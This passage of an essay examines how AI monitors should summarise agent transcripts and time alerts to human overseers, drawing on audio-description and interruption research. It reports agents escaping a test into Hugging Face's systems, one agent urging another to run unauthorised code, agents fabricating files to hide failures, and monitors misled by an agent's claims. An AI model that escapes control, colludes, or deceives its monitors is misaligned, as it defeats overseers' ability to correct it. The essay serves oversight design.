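Liu then let each writer read the full record of earlier rounds, but kept the 300-character limit. In the ten worlds where each model had lost the most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. For the two stronger models, summarising the previous summary caused more of the loss than the length limit did.

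The worlds were artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in real work. A monitor's first-level summaries also come straight from the transcript, so the comparison applies best to running summaries and higher-level ones. Still, before reporting on step 231, the monitor should search the whole transcript again for anything connected to the credential. This requires storing every transcript, but the monitor only has to reread those for the cases it reports.

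### What machine-made audio description misses

AI models that write audio description must also choose what to include, and researchers can compare their choices with those of professionals. *REFRAMED* (Sterner, Lapata and colleagues, 2026) discusses the end of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, where Lisbeth arrives outside Mikael's apartment with a package, sees him leave with Erika, and throws the package away. The couple are visible only from a distance, but the scene makes no sense without them. A model that describes whatever is most prominent on screen could easily leave them out.

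Most earlier tests avoided this difficulty because a person had already selected the exact clip for the model to describe. Sterner and colleagues made models decide both what to describe and when. The models did better than trivial methods but much worse than experts. Tests of AI monitors can have the same flaw as the earlier tests. A test that provides only the suspicious part of a transcript measures how well the monitor explains a problem, but not whether it can find one.

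Venugopalan and colleagues' comparison of AI and professional video descriptions suggests that models are improving unevenly. The Gemini and newer Qwen models scored 0.76 to 0.94 out of 1 for describing important events, while the other models scored 0.51 to 0.59. But with all nine models, viewers would have heard only 56% to 64% of the on-screen words, even counting those spoken aloud in the video. A general description can't replace on-screen text, just as it can't replace the names, amounts and file paths in a transcript.

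The professionals scored 0.73 for important events, lower than several of the models. But the score was based on an AI-made list of events that missed some things people had noticed, such as a truck swerving, so it doesn't show that the models chose better.

Seven blind and partially sighted people also each compared professional descriptions of four videos with descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They preferred the professional version in 15 of 28 comparisons. People often fail to notice gaps in what they are told, so this near tie is weak evidence that the model left out little.

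### Testing a summary with questions

Testing what someone could learn from the summary is more informative. One model reads the full record and writes questions about it. Another answers them from the summary alone, and its errors show what the summary has lost or distorted.

The questions have to cover what the reader can't get elsewhere. *AD4EDU* (2026), a paper on audio description for university lectures, includes instructions for writing questions that someone could answer from the slides but not from the lecturer's words. The equivalent for the database job is a question that someone could answer from the transcript but not from the agent's final message, such as "Who gave the agent the credential it used at step 231?"

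*AD4EDU* tells the model to guess if it has too little information, so with four options it would get about a quarter of the questions right by luck. Liu's questions include the option "the note does not say", which separates missing facts from false ones. A monitor needs this distinction because it should add a missing fact but correct a false one.

Some missing facts matter much more than others. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) weighted each fact missing from a medical summary by its importance to a simulated diagnosis, and the results broadly agreed with clinical experts' judgement. A monitor could similarly weigh a missing fact by having a model make the overseer's decision with and without it.

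Writing good questions takes work. *StoryTeller* (2026), a system for audio description, rewrote 773 of its test questions and kept 618, dropping the rest because a model judged that their clips contained too little to ask about. A person then checked every remaining question.

The main weakness is that whoever writes the questions can overlook the same detail as the summariser. If neither notices the credential, no question will cover it, and the summary will pass. A company can reduce this risk by asking a few fixed questions about every job, such as which credentials the agent used, who provided them, and what it deleted or sent. The answers have to come from the full transcript, so each check requires reading it again.

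### Which remedies work?

Better instructions can greatly reduce omissions when the important facts are easy for the summariser to recognise. In one comparison, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to include important negative findings, preserve quantities and mark missing information as unknown, among other changes. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. In another series, revised instructions cut them from 61 to none. These were the best of many attempts, so the improvement might be smaller on new consultations.

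Instructions to the summary writer helped less in other studies, and they can't do much to preserve a fact whose importance isn't yet apparent. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that specifically asked for users' standing instructions, but the summaries kept fewer than 40% of them in long chat sessions. Liu asked writers to revise the old note, record their evidence or keep a list of open questions, but none of these worked nearly as well as letting them read the full record.

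None of these experiments told the summariser which decision an overseer had to make. Doing so is worth trying, but it could make the summary too narrow. A summary written to help someone decide whether to change a credential might not mention that the agent had also deleted some logs. A company should therefore also keep a general record and the original transcript, as Nagarajan and colleagues recommend, because anyone who later checks a record will miss any fact it leaves out.

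The clearest success is a separate list of facts that the summary must not lose. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages, copy any standing instructions into a list, and attach the list to the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, and compliance in multiple-choice tests rose from about 54% to at least 93%. Making the list took at most 13 seconds per long session. A monitor could keep a similar list of permissions. Adding the credentials an agent used would take more work, because the monitor would also have to read the agent's actions.

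Summarizing in two steps has had mixed results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed each source and then wrote its review from the transcript, it covered 12 percentage points more of the facts and made about four fewer unsupported claims per review. Li and Shi warn that this may overstate the benefit, because they drew the facts from transcripts made by the same model. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing each note, major omissions rose to 47, from 24 with a structured prompt alone, and major fabrications rose from 4 to 25.

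The difference may be due to the older model, or it may arise because a transcription keeps everything while a list of facts is selective. An agent's transcript is already text, so a monitor's first step would be more like listing facts. A company should test this on its own transcripts before relying on it.

Quoting the decisive lines adds only a few words and lets the overseer catch mistakes in the monitor's report. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes summaries in which every item can be traced to specific steps and an agent's claims are kept separate from what its tools recorded. This format has not yet been tested with reviewers. Even with quotations, the overseer won't see lines that the monitor didn't select.

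Comparing independent summaries could reveal some of those lines. If two summarisers each miss the credential 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time. But similar models are likely to make similar mistakes. In Liu's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tended to lose the most in the same worlds, while the weaker models lost the most in others. A different kind of model may therefore be a better second summariser than a near copy, even if it is less capable.

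In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present an AISI tool for analysing long agent transcripts. The tool can have several models label the same behaviour, but they note that agreement between the models doesn't show that the label is right. Only a comparison with a known answer, usually from a human expert, can show that. Disagreement is more useful because it shows the overseer which part of the transcript to open.

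## When should the monitor speak?

An accurate report on step 231 is much less useful if it arrives after the agent has copied the whole backup. But an alert that interrupts another review may make the overseer miss something in that review. Audio describers deal with a milder version of this conflict in every film, and they have rules for it.

### Describers' rules about time

One of the ITC's three "golden rules" is never to talk over dialogue or commentary. Similarly, a monitor should normally wait until the overseer finishes what they are concentrating on, which is usually another case. But it has better reasons than an audio describer to interrupt, because a late warning, unlike a late description, can lead to harm.

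Describers announce something early when there will be no gap later, which the ITC calls signposting. As Vivien walks onto a balcony in *Pretty Woman*, the describer also says where she will sit when she comes back in. This can confuse viewers with some sight, because the words don't match the picture. A monitor could do the same before a period when nobody is on duty. If the agent plans to delete the old database at 3 a.m., the monitor should tell the overseer the evening before. Agents change their plans, so the monitor should call it a plan and later report what happened.

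In *The Silence of the Lambs*, by contrast, the describer mentions the stolen pen only after the theft. The delay does no harm because the pen doesn't matter until Lecter has it in his hands in the "cage" scene. How late a fact can be mentioned depends on when the audience needs it. If the agent asks for access to the backup server, for example, the monitor should mention step 88 alongside the request, because the overseer needs to know about it to decide whether to grant access.

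DCMP advises putting extended description first and compares this to pre-teaching, where students meet the material before the lesson. A monitor could likewise send a short note before the database move begins, listing what the agent has permission to open. An overseer who has read the note should be able to judge an alert about the backup more quickly.

### A rule for interrupting

A monitor needs some way to decide when an alert is worth an interruption. A simple rule is to interrupt now if

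$$p \times d \times t > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the problem is real, $d$ is the damage per minute of delay, $t$ is the number of minutes until the overseer's next natural pause, and $c$ is the extra harm from interrupting now. The left side is the expected harm from waiting. The overseer will spend time on the new case either way, so $c$ covers only what the interruption adds, such as the time to find their place again in the case they left.

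Suppose the overseer is ten minutes from finishing another case when the agent opens the backup. The earlier ranking example gave this case a 5% chance of harm and a possible loss of 400 units. If the agent is stealing the records and needs 20 minutes to copy them, $d$ is 20 units a minute. Waiting would add 0.05 × 20 × 10, or 10 units, to the expected loss. Suppose interrupting wastes two minutes of the overseer's time. The best queue in the ranking example prevented 26 units of loss in 30 minutes, or about 1.7 units every two minutes. That is less than the 10 units from waiting, so the monitor should interrupt.

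Now suppose the monitor reads the transcript after the job has finished. The agent can't copy anything more, but the credential is still in the settings file, where another agent could find it. If that makes $d$ 0.1 units a minute, waiting ten minutes adds only 0.05 units of expected harm, so the monitor can hold the alert until the pause. After nearly six hours, though, the expected harm from waiting would exceed the disruption of interrupting the overseer.

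The rule needs care when the next pause is far off. If the only overseer is asleep and will start work in seven hours, $t$ should be 20 minutes rather than 420, because the agent will have finished copying by then. The loss from waiting is therefore at most 5% of 400, or 20 units. If waking the overseer would take away an hour of good work the next day, $c$ is about 52 units, so under the rule the monitor should let them sleep. Even if the monitor woke them, they might need 15 minutes to reach a computer, and the agent would have copied most of the records by then. In this case the company needs software that can hold the action, rather than an alert.

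The rule doesn't account for the information a monitor can gain by waiting. If the job takes four hours, the agent closes the backup at step 236, about three minutes after opening it. A monitor that waited to see this could downgrade the alert. Waiting those three minutes adds 3 units of expected harm and saves at most 1.7, so it isn't worthwhile here, but it could be if $p$ were 2%.

All of these numbers are guesses, and $d$ is probably the hardest to estimate. The rule is most useful when the two sides differ by a factor of ten or more, as they do if an agent is deleting live records or if it skipped a test last week.

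### What an interruption costs

Psychologists and computer scientists have measured $c$ in offices and laboratories, though not with people who oversee AI agents. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey interrupted 16 students while they edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web. Each interruption was a full-screen window showing the start of a news story, and the student had to choose a headline for it before carrying on.

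The researchers identified natural pauses by asking 25 other people to watch recordings of the tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They then interrupted students either between steps, at a point most of these people agreed on, such as just after a correction, or in the middle of a step, such as while typing. Students found the interruptions between steps less annoying and frustrating, felt less time pressure, and rated the software as more respectful of their work. The paper reports a 56% difference in annoyance, but describes it in one place as a decrease from the worst moment and in another as an increase from the best.

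Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them. The log recorded times only to the nearest second, so it could have missed small differences. Still, this experiment is better evidence that badly timed alerts irritate people than that they slow people down. Irritation matters if it makes overseers dismiss alerts, but Adamczyk and Bailey didn't test whether it does.

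A later study, *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007), used statistical models to detect the pauses. The models detected them reasonably well in unfamiliar tasks, but were worse at telling major pauses from minor ones. Notifications that arrived at pauses frustrated people less than immediate ones, and people reacted to them faster. A monitor would find pauses more easily than these models did, because the review software already records when an overseer closes a case.

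The tasks in *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) were closer to an overseer's work. Interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes had effects of different sizes on reading comprehension, visual search and monitoring a situation. An overseer does all three, so $c$ should include the chance that an interruption leads them to make a mistake in the case they were already reviewing. If that case is serious, $c$ could be far more than two minutes' work.

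### Holding an alert for a limited time

The monitor often won't know when the overseer will next pause. One solution is bounded deferral, where the system holds a message until the person is free, but only up to a set limit. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani) examined how long people at Microsoft stayed busy, using each person's own definition of "busy". Over three working days, 113 people had 4,803 busy spells, averaging 43 seconds. Most ended within a minute or two.

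They also used a week of two people's email to calculate the effect of different limits on the delay. Holding every alert for up to four minutes would have cut the number arriving during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. These figures come from logs, and neither person worked with the delays. An overseer may also concentrate for much longer than 43 seconds. In an earlier study, a software developer stayed in the states where interruptions were most disruptive for an average of more than three minutes, and an overseer's case may take fifteen minutes.

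The interruption rule suggests holding the alert until the expected harm from the wait so far reaches $c$, then interrupting. In the running database job, that takes about 1.7 minutes. If the pause comes sooner, waiting was the best choice. Otherwise, the monitor loses $c$ by waiting and another $c$ by interrupting, twice the loss from interrupting at once. The policy's loss is therefore never more than double that of the best choice in hindsight, however long the pause takes. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, develop a more general version in which harm can grow in different ways over time.

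Aircraft designers instead set fixed periods, during take-off and landing, when an airliner's warning system holds back minor alerts. They do this because a pilot who reacts to a small fault at high speed could cause a worse problem. On the Airbus A320, these periods last roughly from the take-off run until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet, and from 800 feet during landing until it has slowed down on the runway. An engine fire still sets off a warning. The display shows when the system is holding alerts back, so the pilots know that silence doesn't mean everything is working.

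A monitor could hold back alerts while the overseer is doing something urgent, such as shutting down a dangerous agent, just as aircraft hold back some alerts during take-off. It should show how many alerts it is holding, and the company should decide in advance which kinds it will always show immediately. That list is harder to write for AI agents than for aircraft, whose possible faults engineers have studied for decades. An incident involving agents can also keep a team busy for days, rather than the minutes a take-off lasts, and that is too long to hold back any alert.

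Attackers can exploit interruptions too, by setting off many harmless alerts to hide a real one. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an operator who loses concentration whenever a new alert appears. Risk was lowest when the system highlighted only some alerts, which gave the operator time to finish each inspection. Highlighting too few also raised the risk, because more attacks went uninspected. The model assumes that longer inspections are more accurate, and Huang and Zhu didn't test it on people. It supports holding alerts back, but the system shouldn't discard them; less urgent ones can wait in a queue.

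### When people accept interruptions from AI

Studies of AI assistants from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with the older experiments about pauses. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), an AI programming assistant offered unrequested help 398 times. Programmers used the help in 53% of cases, were disrupted by it in 12%, and ignored or didn't notice it in the other 35%. Help worked best between two pieces of work. For example, programmers used it in 73% of cases when it came after they had changed several lines.

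*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, covered 229 unprompted offers from an AI coding assistant. Developers were most receptive when they had just submitted code and were ready to review it. They were least receptive just after rejecting one of the assistant's edits, when they dismissed 62% of its offers. Active participants fell from 18 to 8 during the week, so the people who disliked the interruptions most may have left before the end.

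Even useful advice can annoy people if it comes at the wrong time. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players complained that an AI game helper interrupted them, often before they had finished a move. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it. There may also be no moment that suits everyone. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), people in group chats judged when an AI should have spoken, and they persistently disagreed.

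These results don't carry over fully to oversight. The assistants were offering help with the user's own work, and a programmer who ignores a suggestion loses little. An overseer's job is to receive warnings, so they may accept an interruption that a programmer would resent. It is more worrying that users didn't respond to 35% of offers, because an ignored alert may be no better than no alert.

Leaving people to watch for problems themselves doesn't work well either. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched their agents for mistakes, but mostly found the agents' records too hard to follow. One watched for the agent to finish but regularly missed it. Those who switched to something else lost track of the job.

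Pu and colleagues then built a side panel that quietly listed decisions the agent had made, and tested it with 16 people. Participants switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but their mental workload rose, partly because they had to work out how each item related to the agent's task. A quiet panel could suit alerts that fall below the threshold for interrupting, but not urgent ones, which the overseer may not see in time.

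### Stop, alert or report later

A company can choose between four basic arrangements, which differ mainly in how much harm has already happened when the overseer hears about it.

| Arrangement | Delay before the overseer can act | Cost in attention | Harm it can still prevent in the database case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and ask | None, but the agent has to wait for an answer | High, with a decision at every stop | All harm from opening the backup, if the overseer refuses |
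| Alert while the agent runs | Usually minutes | One interruption per alert | Copying of records that the agent hasn't reached yet |
| Alert afterwards | Minutes to hours after the job ends | Lower, because the alert can wait for a pause | Later misuse of the credential |
| Periodic digest | Up to a day or a week | Lowest per case | Slow or repeated harm, such as other agents using the same credential |

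*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes the first arrangement as a checkpoint, where the agent pauses until a person gives permission or information. It is the only one of the four that can prevent harm from a single fast action. But it works only if people refuse the dangerous requests, and most of Anthropic's paid testers didn't. It also delays the job. If nobody is awake to answer, a database move that stops at step 231 will still be unfinished in the morning. The system can reduce the delay by blocking only the backup and letting the agent continue with the tables that don't depend on it.

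*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines where to put such checkpoints. In a first study with eight people, users who found a mistake at the end had to search for the first wrong step, correct it, and wait while the agent redid everything after it. The paper's model compares the time an extra check takes with the time it is likely to save on searching and redoing. It places more checks where the agent is more likely to make mistakes.

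They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. With checks during the task, people finished in 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the extra checks. Each check took 38% less time because there was less to review. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake happened early and 2% when it happened in the middle, but added 4.5% when it happened late.

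The experiment supports early checks, when a misunderstanding is still easy to fix. It provides less evidence about rare harm. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look carefully, and the only consequence of a mistake was lost time. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. In the database case, there would be a check before the agent used any credential its instructions didn't mention, even late in the job.

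Most companies will need a mixture of stopping the agent, live alerts, delayed alerts and digests. Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because each catches different failures, but warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm people. Stopping the agent makes sense for actions that are rare, fast and hard to undo. A live alert suits harm that builds up over minutes or hours, if someone is available to respond. If the harm is already complete, an alert can wait for a pause in the overseer's work and be nearly as useful as an immediate one. A digest is best for patterns, such as thirty agents that each took the same small shortcut.

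### When a report comes too late

A company could easily conclude from the research on interruptions that its monitor should hold back more than it should. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained access to the internet on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's computers by 11 July. The security alert that led OpenAI to discover this came on 19 July, the same day the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

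OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but wasn't running them on this test. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved these monitors using lessons from the incident, so they may do less well on the next one.

Even an early alert doesn't help if nobody acts on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The test continued. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related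 security incident in July didn't know about the board or understand how much it mattered.

After one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the agents' activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a sensible default because a doubtful case no longer continues when nobody has reached a decision. But agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. During the incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI eventually aims to have software shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

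Digests have a different weakness, which is that an overseer who receives forty items at once will probably skim them, and a serious item then looks much like the routine ones around it. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they often skimmed summaries when reviewing agents' work. Before adding an item to a digest, the monitor should estimate how long the overseer has to act on it. If the exposed credential gives access to a server that the company will open to outside contractors at noon, a five o'clock digest is too late, even if the expected damage per minute is small now.

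The monitor should also keep reassessing the alerts it is holding. A credential that one agent used at 2 a.m. may not justify waking anyone, but if a second agent uses it at 3 a.m., both $p$ and $d$ have gone up, and the alert may now justify it. If an overseer doesn't open an urgent alert within its time limit, the monitor should send it to someone else, because repeating it to a person who is busy or asleep uses up time in which somebody could still stop the agent.

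## Should a monitor describe what happened or judge it?

A monitor could report step 231 of the database job as "The agent tried to steal data" or as "The agent used a credential nobody had given it", and an overseer would probably react differently to each. The monitor can support the second report by pointing to the transcript, but the first is a guess about the agent's purpose. Audio describers have argued over a similar choice for decades, often about whether to describe a facial expression or interpret it.

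### The dispute among describers

Suppose a woman in a film purses her lips and narrows her eyes. An audio describer in the American tradition says exactly that and lets listeners decide what it means. A British describer might say, "She narrows her eyes suspiciously."

DCMP follows the American tradition. It tells describers to include expressive gestures but not the emotions people infer from them. The best argument for this rule is that listeners can't check the description against the screen, so they have no way to notice when a describer mistakes a character's worry for suspicion. If they hear only about her lips and eyes, they can form their own view and change it later.

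The British argument, made by the ITC, is that by the time listeners have worked out what the pursed lips mean, the programme has moved on. Sighted viewers understand the expression at once, so a listener who has to puzzle over it is at a disadvantage even though the describer left nothing out. The ITC adds that British audiences seemed to appreciate this kind of help as long as it wasn't condescending.

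The two sides disagree less than this example suggests. The ITC also tells describers to describe what is there, not to give a personal version of it. It accepts "a dark green moth-eaten sofa", but accepts "hideous" only if the sofa's ugliness matters. It lets describers say that a character stamps her foot "impatiently", but considers "clearly" and "instinctively" too vague and interpretative. DCMP accepts that describers sometimes have to tell young audiences outright what is happening, for example in a flashback.

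Museum describers disagree in much the same way. Hutchinson and Eardley (2020), in *The Accessible Museum*, surveyed 42 people from 12 countries who describe exhibits or train others to do so. Europeans agreed more strongly than Americans that a description should explore an object's meaning and create an emotional experience. But one British describer was wary of trying to create emotion, because "the artwork does that, not the describer".

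### What describers do, and what listeners prefer

*Comparing British and American Audio Description of Movies* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) measured how far the two traditions differ in practice, using 207 films that each had a professional American description and a professional British one. A program scored every sentence for subjectivity, using a dictionary that rates adjectives and accounts for the words that modify them. British sentences averaged 16.2% and American ones 13.3%. British describers used "beautiful" 87 times and American describers 35 times, although the American scripts were longer.

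The difference is consistent but small, and describers in the same country also vary. One British version of *Oppenheimer*, apparently an edited copy of the American script, adds that Oppenheimer looks "slightly nervous" at a lectern, while the BBC's version mentions only that he is standing there. The scores are also a rough guide to the dispute about faces, because they count "beautiful", which doesn't describe a feeling, but not verbs such as "glaring".

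None of this shows which style is better for listeners. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers in Lanzhou, China, played two clips from *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* to 50 visually impaired people. Each person heard one clip with a neutral British script, which the researchers had translated, and the other with a Chinese script that interpreted freely. Benjamin takes a seat by the fire in the neutral script and sits down to wait for his sweetheart in the Chinese one. The same synthetic voice read both scripts.

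Listeners rated the interpretive script as less confusing than the neutral one (1.44 against 2.20 on a five-point scale) and more engaging (3.97 against 3.38), and 80% preferred it. People who had lost their sight after birth found the neutral script less engaging (3.01) than people born with a visual impairment did (3.78).

But the researchers asked listeners how confused they felt and didn't test what they had understood. Someone who hears that Benjamin is waiting for his sweetheart will feel less confused whether or not it is true. Some participants also said that the emotional language made it harder to tell what was happening or where the characters were. Chinese describers usually interpret freely, so participants were probably used to that style, and the film was a romance, which also favours interpretation. The experiment is good evidence that interpretation makes a film more enjoyable,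 but weak evidence that it helps people understand the film correctly.

### The same choice for a monitor

The argument about time applies only partly to an overseer, who can stop and think but has other cases waiting. Suppose a monitor reports, "At step 231, the agent logged in to the backup server as svc-restore." This is as neutral as the description of pursed lips. An overseer who doesn't know that the agent had no permission to use that account will see nothing wrong.

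A monitor that reports "The agent used a credential nobody had given it" is interpreting the action, much as a film describer does with the word "suspiciously", but the overseer can check the claim against the agent's instructions. A monitor that reports "The agent tried to steal data" is also guessing at a motive. The agent could have used the credential to check its work, take a shortcut or steal records. A describer who has seen the whole film knows what happens later, but a monitor often has no later events to confirm its guess.

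A guess of guilt will usually be wrong because real harm is rare. In the earlier example, at most nine of the 80 cases that an overseer reviews each day are harmful. If the monitor accused the agent of wrongdoing in every report, at least 71 accusations would be false. Let $G$ be the average extra loss that an accusation prevents in a harmful case, and $H$ the average loss it causes in a harmless one, for instance by making the overseer stop useful work. Accusations are worthwhile only if

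$$9G > 71H$$

so $G$ has to be about eight times $H$. That is possible when the alternative is losing every customer's records. But overseers would soon learn that the accusations were mostly false, and $G$ would then fall.

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and call a harmful case "a routine check". This is probably more dangerous, because most cases are harmless. Reassuring verdicts will therefore nearly always be right, and an overseer will have little reason to doubt a wrong one.

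### Instructions and flags

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the wording of AI advice changes how far people follow it. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

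One group got no AI advice. The others got advice from a language model, which in some groups the researchers had trained to favour calling the police when the man was African-American or Muslim. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The table gives the odds of calling the police for an African-American man relative to a white man, and for a Muslim man relative to one whose religion the summary didn't mention. A figure of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means the odds were 50% higher.

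| Advice | Clinicians, African-American | Clinicians, Muslim | Non-experts, African-American | Non-experts, Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Instruction from the biased model | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Flag from the biased model | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the figures for instructions differ significantly from 1. People who showed no significant bias on their own became biased when they received instructions from the model, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same model only raised a flag. Clinicians were not significantly less affected by the instructions than non-experts.

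However, flags from the unbiased model also influenced people less than its instructions did. An instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that people did so. A flag raised the odds by 57% among clinicians and had no significant effect among non-experts. Flags may therefore have just made people follow all advice less, without helping them recognise bad advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) offers evidence for this second possibility from an experiment on different ways of presenting AI advice. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

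The results of Adam and colleagues are better evidence against a monitor giving orders than against it making judgements. The flag "risk of violence" is already a judgement. The equivalent for the database job would be "flagged for possible data theft", which is closer to a verdict than to a description of step 231. Participants had also read the call summary, so they could check the flag against it. An overseer who reads only the monitor's report has much less to check it against.

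An instruction still makes sense when the same response is right however the case turns out, as in the earlier example of the $1 key change. Otherwise, the monitor can state the decision the overseer needs to make, as in "Decide whether to change the credential."

A company that uses one monitor for everything also risks repeating the same error in every case. In the simulations in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, biased advice from an algorithm affected outcomes more than equally biased advice from people, whose errors vary from case to case and partly cancel out. If a monitor wrongly treats every backup as part of the job, for example, the overseer will get the same false reassurance each time.

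### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A natural remedy is for the monitor to give reasons with its verdict, so that the overseer can spot bad reasoning. Researchers judge such remedies by two kinds of error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several ways to help people check whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Some people worked alone, and others had an AI fact-checker. Different groups, averaging about 72 people, saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

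When the fact-checker was right, people working alone judged 71.3% of the sentences correctly. Seeing its search results and selected quotations raised this to 79.3%, and also seeing its reasoning and verdicts raised it to 86%. When the fact-checker was wrong, people working alone judged 61.5% correctly, and those who saw only the search results and quotations did about as well (64.0%). But people who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than those working alone.

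The explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The overall verdict alone did no significant harm, but adding a confidence score to it did. The participants had read several warnings that the fact-checker could be misleading.

Other experiments had similar results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring, and any wrong suggestion from an AI led to more mistakes. Adding written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text did not. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared AI explanations with passages from the source document. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, even though they didn't trust the explanations more than the document itself. The passages made people accept fewer answers and tend towards rejecting correct ones, so evidence without a verdict can also lead to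 mistakes.

The benefit of evidence may also fade with practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised participants, accuracy without help was 82.7% across all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full explanation with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. Overseers do the same work every day, so a format that helps new staff may not help them a year later.

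A monitor could apply these results by quoting the relevant steps and leaving out its conclusion about motive, but its choice of quotations would still influence the overseer. Fact-checking is also easier than overseeing an agent in one respect, because people can search the web for other sources, while most of the evidence about an agent is in its transcript and the company's own records.

### Whose account does the overseer read?

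The agent's own account may contain the only direct statement of why it opened the backup, but the statement may be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' written reasoning did not match what drove their actions. They also cite work in which agents hid failures by making up files or presenting unsupported results. They recommend comparing summaries of an agent's work with the raw record of its actions.

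A second AI model doesn't automatically provide an independent account, because it usually reads the agent's reasoning too. Anthropic's monitors missed the upload of a malicious package partly because they accepted the agent's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor could reduce this risk by first describing what happened using only the agent's commands and their results, then reading the agent's comments and noting any differences. This takes a second pass, and it doesn't help when the commands are ambiguous.

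The monitor should also make clear which statements come from the agent. "The agent opened the backup to check row counts" presents the agent's explanation as a fact. "The agent wrote that it opened the backup to check row counts" is only three words longer and doesn't imply that the explanation is true. The monitor can then test the explanation against the agent's later steps. In this case the later steps fit the explanation, but they don't show that anyone would have allowed the access.

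Giving the overseer two opposing accounts may not help. In one version of their experiment, Jain and colleagues showed people one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This prevented over-reliance, but people did no better than they did without help, even when the fact-checker's own verdict was right. They may have ignored both arguments. If the monitor and the agent disagree about step 231, the backup server's log will probably help the overseer more than their two accounts.

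### A compromise

A monitor could avoid a verdict but still explain why a case matters. It would give the observed act, the rule it may break, the most plausible innocent explanation and its own confidence:

> At step 231, the agent opened a customer backup with a credential nobody had given it. This may break the rule that agents use only the credentials in their instructions. The agent may have been checking its work, since it compared row counts and closed the backup at step 236. The estimated chance of harm is 5%.

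Describing the observed act has the most empirical support, because Jain and colleagues found that selected evidence helped people without causing over-reliance. However, they tested this only on fact-checking, with people who were fairly new to the task.

None of these experiments tested naming the rule an action may break. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) suggests why it could help. In that study, an AI model broke difficult cases into smaller questions and passed some of them to people. This improved accuracy on several kinds of task but not on detecting deception. The model asked about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, but never whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A neutral list of an agent's actions could fail in the same way, whereas naming the rule tells the overseer what to look for. The monitor should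 say "may break" rather than "breaks", because there could be an exception it doesn't know about.

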